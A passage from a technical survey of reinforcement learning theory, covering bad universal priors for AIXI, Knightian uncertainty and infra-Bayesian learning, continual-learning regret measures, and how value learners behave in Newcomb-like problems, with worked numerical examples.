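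The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because it changes the total number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no similar bound holds for AIXI. An agent sees only the results of the actions it took, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

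They build a bad prior from any computable policy, such as "never repair the machine". They add an environment that looks exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent obeys the policy, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first disobedient act. The new prior weights this environment and the usual mixture in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. While the agent obeys, both make the same predictions, so the evidence never changes the ratio. Even if the usual mixture promises the highest possible return for disobeying, the agent values disobedience at no more than

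ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects obedience to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, an agent that earns 2% of the maximum will never try anything else.

This "dogmatic prior" still includes every computable environment, so realizability alone doesn't make an agent act well. With such a prior, AIXI could end up predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that maximized only its next reward would do well in the same task, because the prospect of future penalties wouldn't affect its choices.

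The result also weakens two of the main claims that AIXI is optimal. One was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. If two policies ever act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards the first forever and punishes the second.

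The other claim, that AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence (the sum in the formula above), depends on which language the measure uses. An AIXI built with one language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI does learn to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but with a dogmatic prior this can mean only that it correctly predicts a low reward.

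Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is an unnatural choice, but no one has found a definition of a natural language that excludes it. One proposal is to require that the chosen language and a reference language can each imitate the other with a short program. But with ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the ordinary one needs few bits to imitate the dogmatic one if the policy is simple. The proposal also leaves open which reference language to use. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes two other bad priors. One makes an agent with a limited lifetime indifferent between all its actions, and the other stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

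The usual remedy is to explore more, and Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling as one way to do so. But an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior faces the dangers that Cohen and colleagues described.

### Death or ignorance

AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of its hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. Researchers have usually treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it could equally represent ignorance about what happens next.

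The choice of how to interpret the missing probability can change what the agent does. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the predictions stop with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The weight of a reward halves at every step, starting at 1/2. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3.

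If the gap means ignorance, the agent might consider every way the history could continue and assume the worst. The lowest possible reward in this example is 1, so the agent assumes it will receive 1 at every later step. Always taking action 2 is now worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. When 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, assuming the worst gives the same values as assuming death, so the standard definition of AIXI can be read either way. Wyeth and Hutter use their method to extend AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions. They note that treating the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and that an agent could instead rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

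### Ellsberg's urn

Uncertainty for which the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability is known as Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known illustration in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and you can choose between bets that pay $90:

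| Bet | Wins on | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | $30 | $30 |
| B | Black | $0 | $60 |
| C | Red or yellow | $30 | $90 |
| D | Black or yellow | $60 | $60 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If they only want to maximise their chance of winning, no single probability for black fits both choices. Preferring A would mean they think black is less likely than red, while preferring D would mean they think it is more likely, since yellow wins in both C and D.

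The choices do make sense for someone who considers every possible number of black balls and judges each bet by its worst case. This person's belief is a set of probability distributions, Ψ, and the value of a bet f is its lower expectation:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

The rule is called maximin because it maximises the minimum. It differs from risk measures that penalise variable returns, which apply even when the odds are known, as in bet A.

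### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP applies this rule to sequential decisions. Each state and action has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state and reward, and the agent plans as if an opponent will pick the worst one at every step:

V(s) = maxₐ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′, r)(r + γV(s′))

Suppose each run wears out a Good machine with a probability that may change from run to run, and the operator knows only that this probability is between 0.1 and 0.4. The worst case is always 0.4. With γ = 0.9, a Good machine is then worth 47.1 if the operator repairs it whenever it is Worn and 53.0 if the operator never repairs it, so the robust choice is never to repair.

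If the true probability is always 0.1, this caution lowers the machine's value from 83.5 with repairs to 71.6 without them. If the operator could narrow the range to between 0.1 and 0.3, repairing would be the robust choice. A robust agent doesn't need a prior over the range, but someone still has to choose the range, and that choice can determine the policy.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A robust planner is given its sets of distributions, but a learner has to find out which sets describe the world. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to present in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, is a theory of learning in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a household robot's hypothesis might give exact probabilities for how objects move but only loose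 limits on what people will do. The hypothesis can be true even if no simple program could predict people's behavior, as long as they stay within those limits.

Gelb illustrates the advantage with a bettor called Bob, who faces two yes-or-no questions and thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. An opponent, Omega, chooses which question he must answer. Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he expects to gain 5 cents per round. But Omega knows the answers, can predict Bob's, and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round.

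An infra-Bayesian bettor who knows nothing about how Omega chooses would include this possibility in the set and refuse to bet. Bob could also avoid the loss, but only by believing that his answer affects which answer is correct. Refusing costs the infra-Bayesian 5 cents a round if Omega chooses at random.

### Updating without changing the plan

Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating one. Suppose you have chosen D, black or yellow, from Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball, tells you that it isn't yellow, and offers to let you switch to C, red or yellow. If you apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the probability of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3 and that of red from 1/3 to 1. The worst-case expected payoff is $0 for D and $30 for C, so you switch, even though you preferred D before the draw and both bets would have won on yellow.

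Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by keeping a record of what the excluded outcomes would have paid. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, which gives a return f the value

λE_μ[f] + b

When the agent observes an event L, it makes the update

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The first part keeps only the histories in which L happens. The second increases the offset by the expected return g from the histories that L rules out. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed return of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 is worth 1.

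Let k be the number of black balls in the urn. Yellow would have paid $90 with probability (60 − k)/90, so the offset is 60 − k dollars. Red adds $30, for a total of 90 − k dollars, which is $30 in the worst case. Black adds k dollars, for a total of $60 whatever k is. You therefore keep D, as you originally planned.

If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. If it contains more than one distribution, the agent has to know what reward it would have received in situations that didn't occur, which an ordinary Bayesian can ignore.

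### Regret against a guarantee

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove how quickly an agent can learn with such hypotheses. In every round the agent picks an action, and nature picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action. Nature may take the whole history into account and try to harm the agent. Regret after T rounds is

T × (the best reward per round that the hypothesis guarantees) − (the expected reward earned)

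in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy don't compare the agent with the best policy in hindsight, because in some robust MDPs regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If one guarantees a reward of 0.4 per round and another guarantees 0.7, an agent with low regret against both must earn nearly 0.7 or more. It can therefore take advantage of a favorable environment, provided one of its hypotheses describes what makes the environment favorable.

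Their algorithm forms its predictions with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the hypothesis. Another, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market's odds overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds stayed bad, a bettor with a true hypothesis would keep profiting until it had more than the total wealth. That is impossible, so the odds can't stay bad for long. The agent then chooses actions that either have low regret or help it tell the hypotheses apart.

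For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, regret grows no faster than

H√(S³AT)

apart from logarithmic factors, if the total reward in an episode is suitably bounded. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes, whereas √T is 1,000. The new bound has a worse dependence on the number of states, so it is better only when T is large. The algorithm is also too slow for practical use, and it is an open question whether a fast one can achieve the √T rate.

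### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for problems with a single state. A set of distributions can be infinite, but its corners are enough to find the worst case, so the agent stores only those. At each step it calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a list, picks the best policy, draws an action from it and updates the corners. When given a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

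In another bandit test, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, in ways that past results did not reveal. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, this is 0.3 less than the better arm's expected payoff, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can fall short by 0.5. But the Bayesian agents used for comparison were each certain of one extreme case. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

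The most informative test had two arms, one that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that did so with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior over both which arm was better and whether the world was risky, and either chose the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or used Thompson sampling.

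| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65.0% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
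| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. In a safe world, choosing the worse arm 99 times gives an agent a regret of 39.6.

A moderately cautious prior would have prevented the disasters. The reported regrets imply that the dangerous arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, for an average loss of 10. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would avoid the dangerous arm if it believed the probability of a risky world was above 4%. The test therefore shows what happens when a Bayesian agent is almost certain that a dangerous world is safe, not that Bayesian agents generally fail in dangerous worlds.

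Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor forecasts the agent's choice. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues compared it with the best possible score and argued that a causal decision theorist would do worse, but they did not run a rival agent.

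### Are worst-case guarantees too weak?

Critics of infra-Bayesianism object that a guarantee about the worst case can be of little use. In one example, an agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether a meteor will soon destroy the world. Working is worth 100 if no meteor comes and 1 if one does, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 50 if no meteor comes and 2 if one does. The meteor is the worst case for both options, and 2 is more than 1, so the agent says goodbye, even though working would be worth twice as much if no meteor came.

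Defenders reply that a hypothesis under which every action is equally bad doesn't affect the agent's choice, which is true but doesn't cover this example. A better reply is that the agent can use ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. If it gives the meteor a probability of 1 in 1,000, working is worth about 99.9 and saying goodbye about 50. The agent's behaviour then depends on which uncertainties its designer treats as Knightian, as the test with risky worlds also showed.

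The guarantees also depend on assumptions about learning. Appel and Kosoy's agent starts each episode afresh, so it can't fall into a permanent trap. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. In their test with changing probabilities, this growth is unavoidable if regret is measured against the better arm, because the agent can't predict from past results which arm will be better next. The same agent has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's standard, because it always gets the 0.4 that its hypothesis guarantees.

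Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. The learner no longer needs a complete description of the world, but at least one of its partial descriptions must be true, and its guarantee is only as good as the best true description allows.

### The big world hypothesis

Another response to a world the learner cannot fully model is to stop treating an optimal policy as the aim of learning. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues criticize the field for treating learning as a search for a solution, which they call its second dogma. On that view, a program that learns backgammon is supposed to reach excellent play and then stop learning. They propose treating learning as endless adaptation, and point out that Sutton and Barto's textbook already describes an agent as always trying to increase its reward, without necessarily reaching the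 maximum. They leave open how to judge an agent that never stops learning.

The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024, gives a reason to expect that an agent will never finish learning. The world is much more complex than any agent in it, so even a world whose laws never change will seem to the agent to keep changing. Suppose a controller has room for only one estimate of how quickly its machine wears out, and the machine wears faster in summer. A fixed average would be too low in summer and too high the rest of the year, so the controller does better to keep revising its estimate, even if the seasons follow a regular pattern.

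Lewandowski and colleagues, who modelled an agent as a pattern inside a larger computation, turned the hypothesis into a measurable objective. They call it interactivity, and define it as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour given past behaviour)

where K is again the length of the shortest program, and behaviour includes what the agent observes as well as what it does. An agent that repeats one action scores low because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. They proved that an agent's size limits how high it can score.

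Nobody can compute K in general, so the practical measure compares the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor with those of one that keeps learning. An agent that stops learning can't be optimal by this measure. This follows largely from the definition, because the two predictors are identical if learning stops, which makes the score zero. The result doesn't show that an agent pursuing some other reward must keep learning.

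They also tested agents that observed only their own actions. Agents with deep linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, and scored higher with larger networks, especially deeper ones. Agents with standard nonlinear networks collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. These agents had only their own changing behaviour to predict, so a learner of this kind can fail even in a simple world.

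### Hindsight rationality

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) propose a way to judge an agent that never finishes. They use the history-based definition of an environment, which assumes almost nothing about it. The agent has a fixed set of policies and a learning rule that picks one at each step. A deviation is a systematic change to those picks, such as "always use policy π instead".

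The deviation regret is the agent's expected return if it applied the deviation from a given step on, minus its expected return if it carried on unchanged, averaged over all the steps so far. Both returns are discounted, cover the same fixed number of future steps, and are calculated from the history the agent has actually reached at that step. An agent is hindsight rational if this average tends to zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

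From a Worn machine, an operator who never repairs can expect a value of 40, while the deviation "repair whenever the machine is Worn" is worth 52.5. With a long enough horizon, each step with a Worn machine therefore adds 12.5 to the regret. This is true even if the machine has been Worn for years, because the comparison starts again from each new situation.

In a longer paper with the same title, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) used the measure to diagnose a failure. They trained ten agents for 50 million steps with proximal policy optimisation in a simulated swimming task that never reset. All ten learned to swim, but all had failed within about 20 million steps. The deviations they considered were switches back to earlier saved versions of each agent's network. Once an agent had failed, the best saved version almost always earned more reward than the current one from the same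 situations. The agents had therefore found better policies and lost them. A fall in average reward alone would not have shown this.

Bowling and Elelimy answer the objection that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned, because the agent didn't follow it. They reply that an agent can estimate this if it acts randomly enough, by giving more weight to rewards that followed actions the deviation would have favoured. Elelimy and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value if the agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability at each step. However, if that minimum probability is 0.1 and the horizon is ten steps, a single stretch of experience can have a weight of ten billion, so the estimate may need an impractical amount of data.

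Another objection is that an agent that had deviated from the beginning would have ended up in different situations. Policy regret, an older measure, accounts for this by comparing what the agent earned with what it would have earned by deviating from the start. Bowling and Elelimy reply that they instead measure how much the agent would gain by deviating in the situations it actually reached.

Elelimy and colleagues illustrate the difference between policy regret and deviation regret with two states. Staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step, staying in state 2 gives 2, and switching between them gives −10. With a γ of 0.5, staying in state 1 forever is worth 2, and switching to state 2 is worth −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8. An agent that starts in state 2 and reaches state 1 while exploring should therefore stay there. Policy regret would still compare it with an agent that never left state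 2, but deviation regret would not. If γ were above 11/12, switching back would be worthwhile, and the two measures would agree.

The last objection is that deviation regret does not rank agents, and Bowling and Elelimy concede that this is fair. Two agents can reach different situations, and the one with less regret may have had an easier time. In an example from the longer paper, an agent's first move leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock or to endless games of Go against a strong player. An agent that happens to choose rock-paper-scissors will win more than one that chooses Go, even if the Go player is much better at learning. Deviation regret tests whether each agent adapts well to the game it is playing, so an engineer choosing between two controllers may still need to compare their returns.

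Elelimy and colleagues also discuss the worry that an agent could reduce its regret by going somewhere it has nothing to learn. They suggest gradually lengthening the horizon, so that the agent keeps incurring regret for staying if there is a way out. If there is no way out, they consider the agent to be doing the best it can. But then an operator who wrecks the machine beyond repair has no further regret, since no policy would earn more. The regret for the step that wrecked it shrinks towards zero as it is averaged over more and more steps.

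## Acting when the environment predicts the agent

A decision is Newcomb-like if its outcome depends on both the agent's act and a prediction of the agent's policy or choice. For example, an insurer might set the operator's premium by predicting the operator's decisions about repairs. The name comes from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

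### Newcomb's problem

The infra-Bayesian agent faced this problem with small prizes. In the original version, you can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, or nothing if it expected you to two-box.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) works out the case of a predictor who is right 90% of the time. An evidential decision theorist weights each outcome by its probability given the act, so one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. With these prizes, one-boxing is worth more if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

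A causal decision theorist counts only an act's effects, and nothing you do now can change what is in the box. If m is your probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000m and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever m is.

In symbols, let s be the hidden state of the world, such as the contents of the box. An evidential agent maximises

Σₛ P(s | a) u(s, a)

and a causal agent maximises

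Σₛ P(s) u(s, a)

They differ only in whether the act a changes the probability of s.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example that favours the causal answer. A parasite makes people fond of cats, and someone hands you a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and can't infect you, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite. An evidential agent refuses, although refusing would not cure an infection. Philosophers are divided about Newcomb's problem. The paper cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

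*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calls the problems that divide the two theories exotic and notes that they typically involve a highly accurate predictor. Everitt and colleagues think problems with the same structure are fairly common, because when the stakes are high the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. For example, employers try to predict whether an applicant will be trustworthy, and someone who can read a program's source code may predict the program's behavior much more accurately.

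### A value learner in Newcomb's problem

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) extends the MDP to environments that predict the agent. In its Newcomblike decision process, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy π as well as on the state and action. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, so the model also covers people who respond irrationally.

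Suppose a driverless car runs an experiment in which it chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the experiment may well show that careful driving is worth the extra time. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully, people learn this and start cutting in front of it, which makes its journeys much longer. The experiment compared two actions under one policy, so it could not show how other drivers would respond to a new policy.

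Their version of Newcomb's problem has the same feature. The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p but can't foresee which action the agent will draw. It fills the opaque box with probability p.

| Choice | Reward if the box is full | Reward if it is empty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Two-box | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10p |

The policy as a whole earns

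p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is always to one-box, which earns 10. Always two-boxing earns 5.

A Q-learning agent instead learns the worst policy. If it starts with p = 0.5, one-boxing gives an average reward of 5 and two-boxing gives 10, so it two-boxes more often. By the time p has fallen to 0.1, the averages have dropped to 1 and 6. Two-boxing still gives 5 more, so the agent keeps shifting toward it until it always two-boxes.

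The Bellman optimality equation fails here too. It requires the value of the best policy to equal the value of the best single action under that policy. But an agent that always one-boxes earns 10, and it would earn 15 by two-boxing once.

### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every action it can select is best, given that the agent follows that policy. In other words, π(a | s) is above zero only if a has the highest action value Qπ(s, a). In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because the predictor then fills the opaque box and taking both boxes would pay more. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because the predictor then leaves the opaque box empty and taking only that box would pay nothing.

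Bell and colleagues proved that if a value learner's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable one, at least in the states the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner ends up taking the actions it values most, and that its values become accurate if its policy settles. If the learner settled on a policy that was not ratifiable, it would come to value a better action more highly and would change its policy. Tabular Q-learning and SARSA meet the second assumption if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, the learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to the policy.

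When the environment's response varies continuously with the agent's policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but it may not be a good one. Suppose an agent picks A or B, and its opponent draws from the same policy. The agent gets 2 if both pick A, 1 if both pick B, and 0 otherwise. Always picking B is ratifiable, because picking A against an opponent who picks B earns 0. A learner can therefore get stuck earning 1 when it could earn 2.

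The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, with p now the probability of action 1, action 2 gives a reward of −100(p − ½)² and action 1 always gives 1 more. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.505 and has an expected reward of about 0.5. But action 1 gives more reward than action 2 under every policy, so the only ratifiable policy always takes action 1, and its reward is −24.

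The theorem need not hold for a learner that stops exploring. If the learner always one-boxes, it never finds out that two-boxing would earn 15, and it keeps earning 10. But in the example with the two actions, a learner can't settle on the best policy even if it stops exploring, because that policy takes both actions and the learner sees that one of them earns more.

### Death in Damascus

Some value learners never settle on a policy. In a story by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death will come for you tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. You survive if you are in the other city, but Death predicts your policy and goes where you are more likely to be. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death goes to each city with the same probability as you do, and surviving earns a reward of 10.

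If you choose Damascus with probability d, going there is worth 10(1 − d) and going to Aleppo is worth 10d. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy and earns 5 per day. An ε-greedy learner always prefers one city, so it can't settle on this policy. It goes to Damascus until Aleppo looks better, then switches, and later switches back. Even if it visits both cities equally often over a year, Death can predict its choice on most days. If it picks its favourite city 90% of the time, it earns only 1.8 per day.

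A softmax learner does better because it can mix actions whose values are close. It takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where the temperature β shrinks over time. Bell and colleagues tested such learners on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which earns 6.67. They ran 20,000 simulations for each of many cooling schedules, and 510,000 for each schedule in a range they examined in detail. The learners reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

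Even with slow cooling, a learner's policy may never settle. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner's policy provably never does, because the learner tends to move away from the only ratifiable policy when it gets near. They suspect the same of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the agent does, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Neither a softmax learner nor an ε-greedy one settled in five runs each, and the ε-greedy learner's swings between moves grew longer. The best policy is to play the same move every time, which always ends in a draw and earns 0. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because against an opponent who always plays rock, for example, paper looks better. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which loses 3 per round on average.

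### What a policy gradient leaves out

Bell and colleagues leave policy gradient methods to future work, but a short calculation shows what such a method does in their Newcomb's problem. Write q₁ and q₂ for the average rewards of one-boxing and two-boxing. The policy earns

J(p) = p q₁(p) + (1 − p) q₂(p)

By the product rule, its slope is

J′(p) = (q₁ − q₂) + (p q₁′ + (1 − p) q₂′) = −5 + 10 = 5

The −5 is the loss from one-boxing more often while the predictor's behaviour stays the same, and the +10 is the gain from the predictor filling the box more often. REINFORCE estimates only the −5, because its derivation assumes that the policy affects the environment only through the agent's actions. It therefore moves p in the wrong direction at every step, and more data would not correct this.

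The omission doesn't always matter. In Death in Damascus, REINFORCE estimates a slope of 10 − 20d, while the true slope is 20 − 40d. The estimate is half the correct size but always has the right sign, so the method still moves toward choosing each city with equal probability.

An agent can find the full slope by comparing policies directly. If it one-boxes 40% of the time for a month and earns an average of 7, then one-boxes 60% of the time the next month and earns an average of 8, the correct slope of 5 follows from the difference. To apply the same idea to larger problems, Bell and colleagues mention learning to predict reward as a function of the whole policy, but they think it remains to be seen how practical this is.

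### When repeating what has worked leads to one-boxing

*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. If an agent faces many Newcomb-like problems and repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards, it learns to act as evidential decision theory recommends, and so one-boxes. Some learning theorists argue that any reinforcement learner would do the same, because it would learn a model in which one-boxing causes the money.

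The two results concern different predictors. If the predictor foresees the action the agent will actually take, including the result of any coin toss, one-boxing always gives a reward of 10 and two-boxing always gives 5. As Bell and colleagues point out, this is an ordinary MDP, and a value learner one-boxes. A policy that one-boxes with probability p has an average reward of 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, as before, so each policy has the same value under both predictors, and only the action values differ.

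| What the predictor foresees | Learner values actions | Learner values policies |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Only the policy | Two-boxes | One-boxes |

The same distinction applies to an evidential agent. If the agent knows its own p and the predictor knows nothing beyond p, the action the agent draws gives no further evidence about what is in the box. Two-boxing is then better, even by evidential standards, if the agent evaluates each action separately. It one-boxes only if it treats its choice of policy as the evidence. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues tested one-boxed because it compares whole policies.

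A learner can also mix up the two kinds of value. Suppose it spends 100 rounds with p = 0.9 and 100 rounds with p = 0.1, and the predictor tracks the policy. Within each period, two-boxing yields an average of 5 more per round. Over all 200 rounds, however, one-boxing averages 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8, because most of the one-boxing happened when the box was usually full. A learner that pools its history would therefore favour one-boxing for a while. If it then settled on one-boxing but kept exploring, the occasional reward of 15 from two-boxing would draw it away again.

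Other predictors learn from the agent's past choices. If the predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat its last action, one-boxing lowers the current reward by 5 and raises the next one by 10, so it is worthwhile if γ is above ½. This is also an ordinary MDP if the state includes the last action. A learner that counts only the immediate reward will two-box, a mistake that resembles what psychologists call melioration.

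Some problems are not ordinary MDPs even when the environment foresees the action itself. In XOR blackmail, a blackmailer knows whether a house has termites and can foresee whether its owner would pay. The owner receives a letter demanding $1,000 only if the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. Suppose termites come in 10% of years and do $1,000,000 of damage. An owner who pays receives letters only in years without termites and loses $100,900 a year on average, while one who refuses receives them only in years with termites and loses $100,000.

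Refusing is the better policy, but a value learner would learn to pay, because it loses $1,000 whenever it pays after a letter and $1,000,000 whenever it refuses. It can't tell from these losses that its willingness to pay causes most of the letters.

### Acting many times

Everitt and colleagues extended evidential and causal decision theory to agents that act repeatedly. An evidential agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole future policy as evidence about the hidden state. The choice makes no difference for a causal agent, because it treats its actions as set from outside, and setting a future action this way gives no evidence about the present.

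In their example, a person who may have the cat parasite can pay for a test and a cure, and may later meet a kitten. An agent that uses its whole policy as evidence notes that it would not pet the kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor, even though it may never meet a kitten. An agent that uses only its next action as evidence does not have this reassurance yet, so it goes to the doctor.

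Both kinds of evidential agent also avoid free information. They refuse a chance to look inside the opaque box before choosing, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw. A causal agent doesn't mind looking, since it will take both boxes anyway.

A causal agent has a different weakness. Suppose that, before the prediction, it can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. It signs, because the contract makes one-boxing the better act and so causes the predictor to fill the box. With a reliable predictor, it ends up with $700,000, while an evidential agent gets $1,000,000 without a contract.

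These differences don't appear in an ordinary MDP because its function p(s′, r | s, a) already gives the probability of each result of an action. When the action is also evidence about a hidden state, the modeler has to decide whether that function means the probability given that the agent takes the action or the probability if something outside the model sets the action. Everitt and colleagues point out that Savage's decision theory also leaves this choice open.

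### Agents rewarded by an overseer

The rewards can also favour one decision theory. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who estimates how much utility each action achieved. The agent and the overseer can each reason causally or evidentially, and which theory the agent's choices follow depends on what the overseer observes.

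| What the overseer observes | Overseer | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Either kind | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| Only the action | Evidential | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Only the action | Causal | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |

If the overseer counts the money, the score depends on what was in the box, and the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. If the overseer sees only the action, it scores the agent by its own estimate of that action's value. With a 90% reliable predictor, an evidential overseer would give 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Even a causal agent then one-boxes, because its action causes the score.

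A designer who wants the overseer to settle such questions should therefore have it score actions before it sees their results. This makes the reward less accurate, which may slow learning. Oesterheld assumes a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes actual reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Bounded inductive rationality

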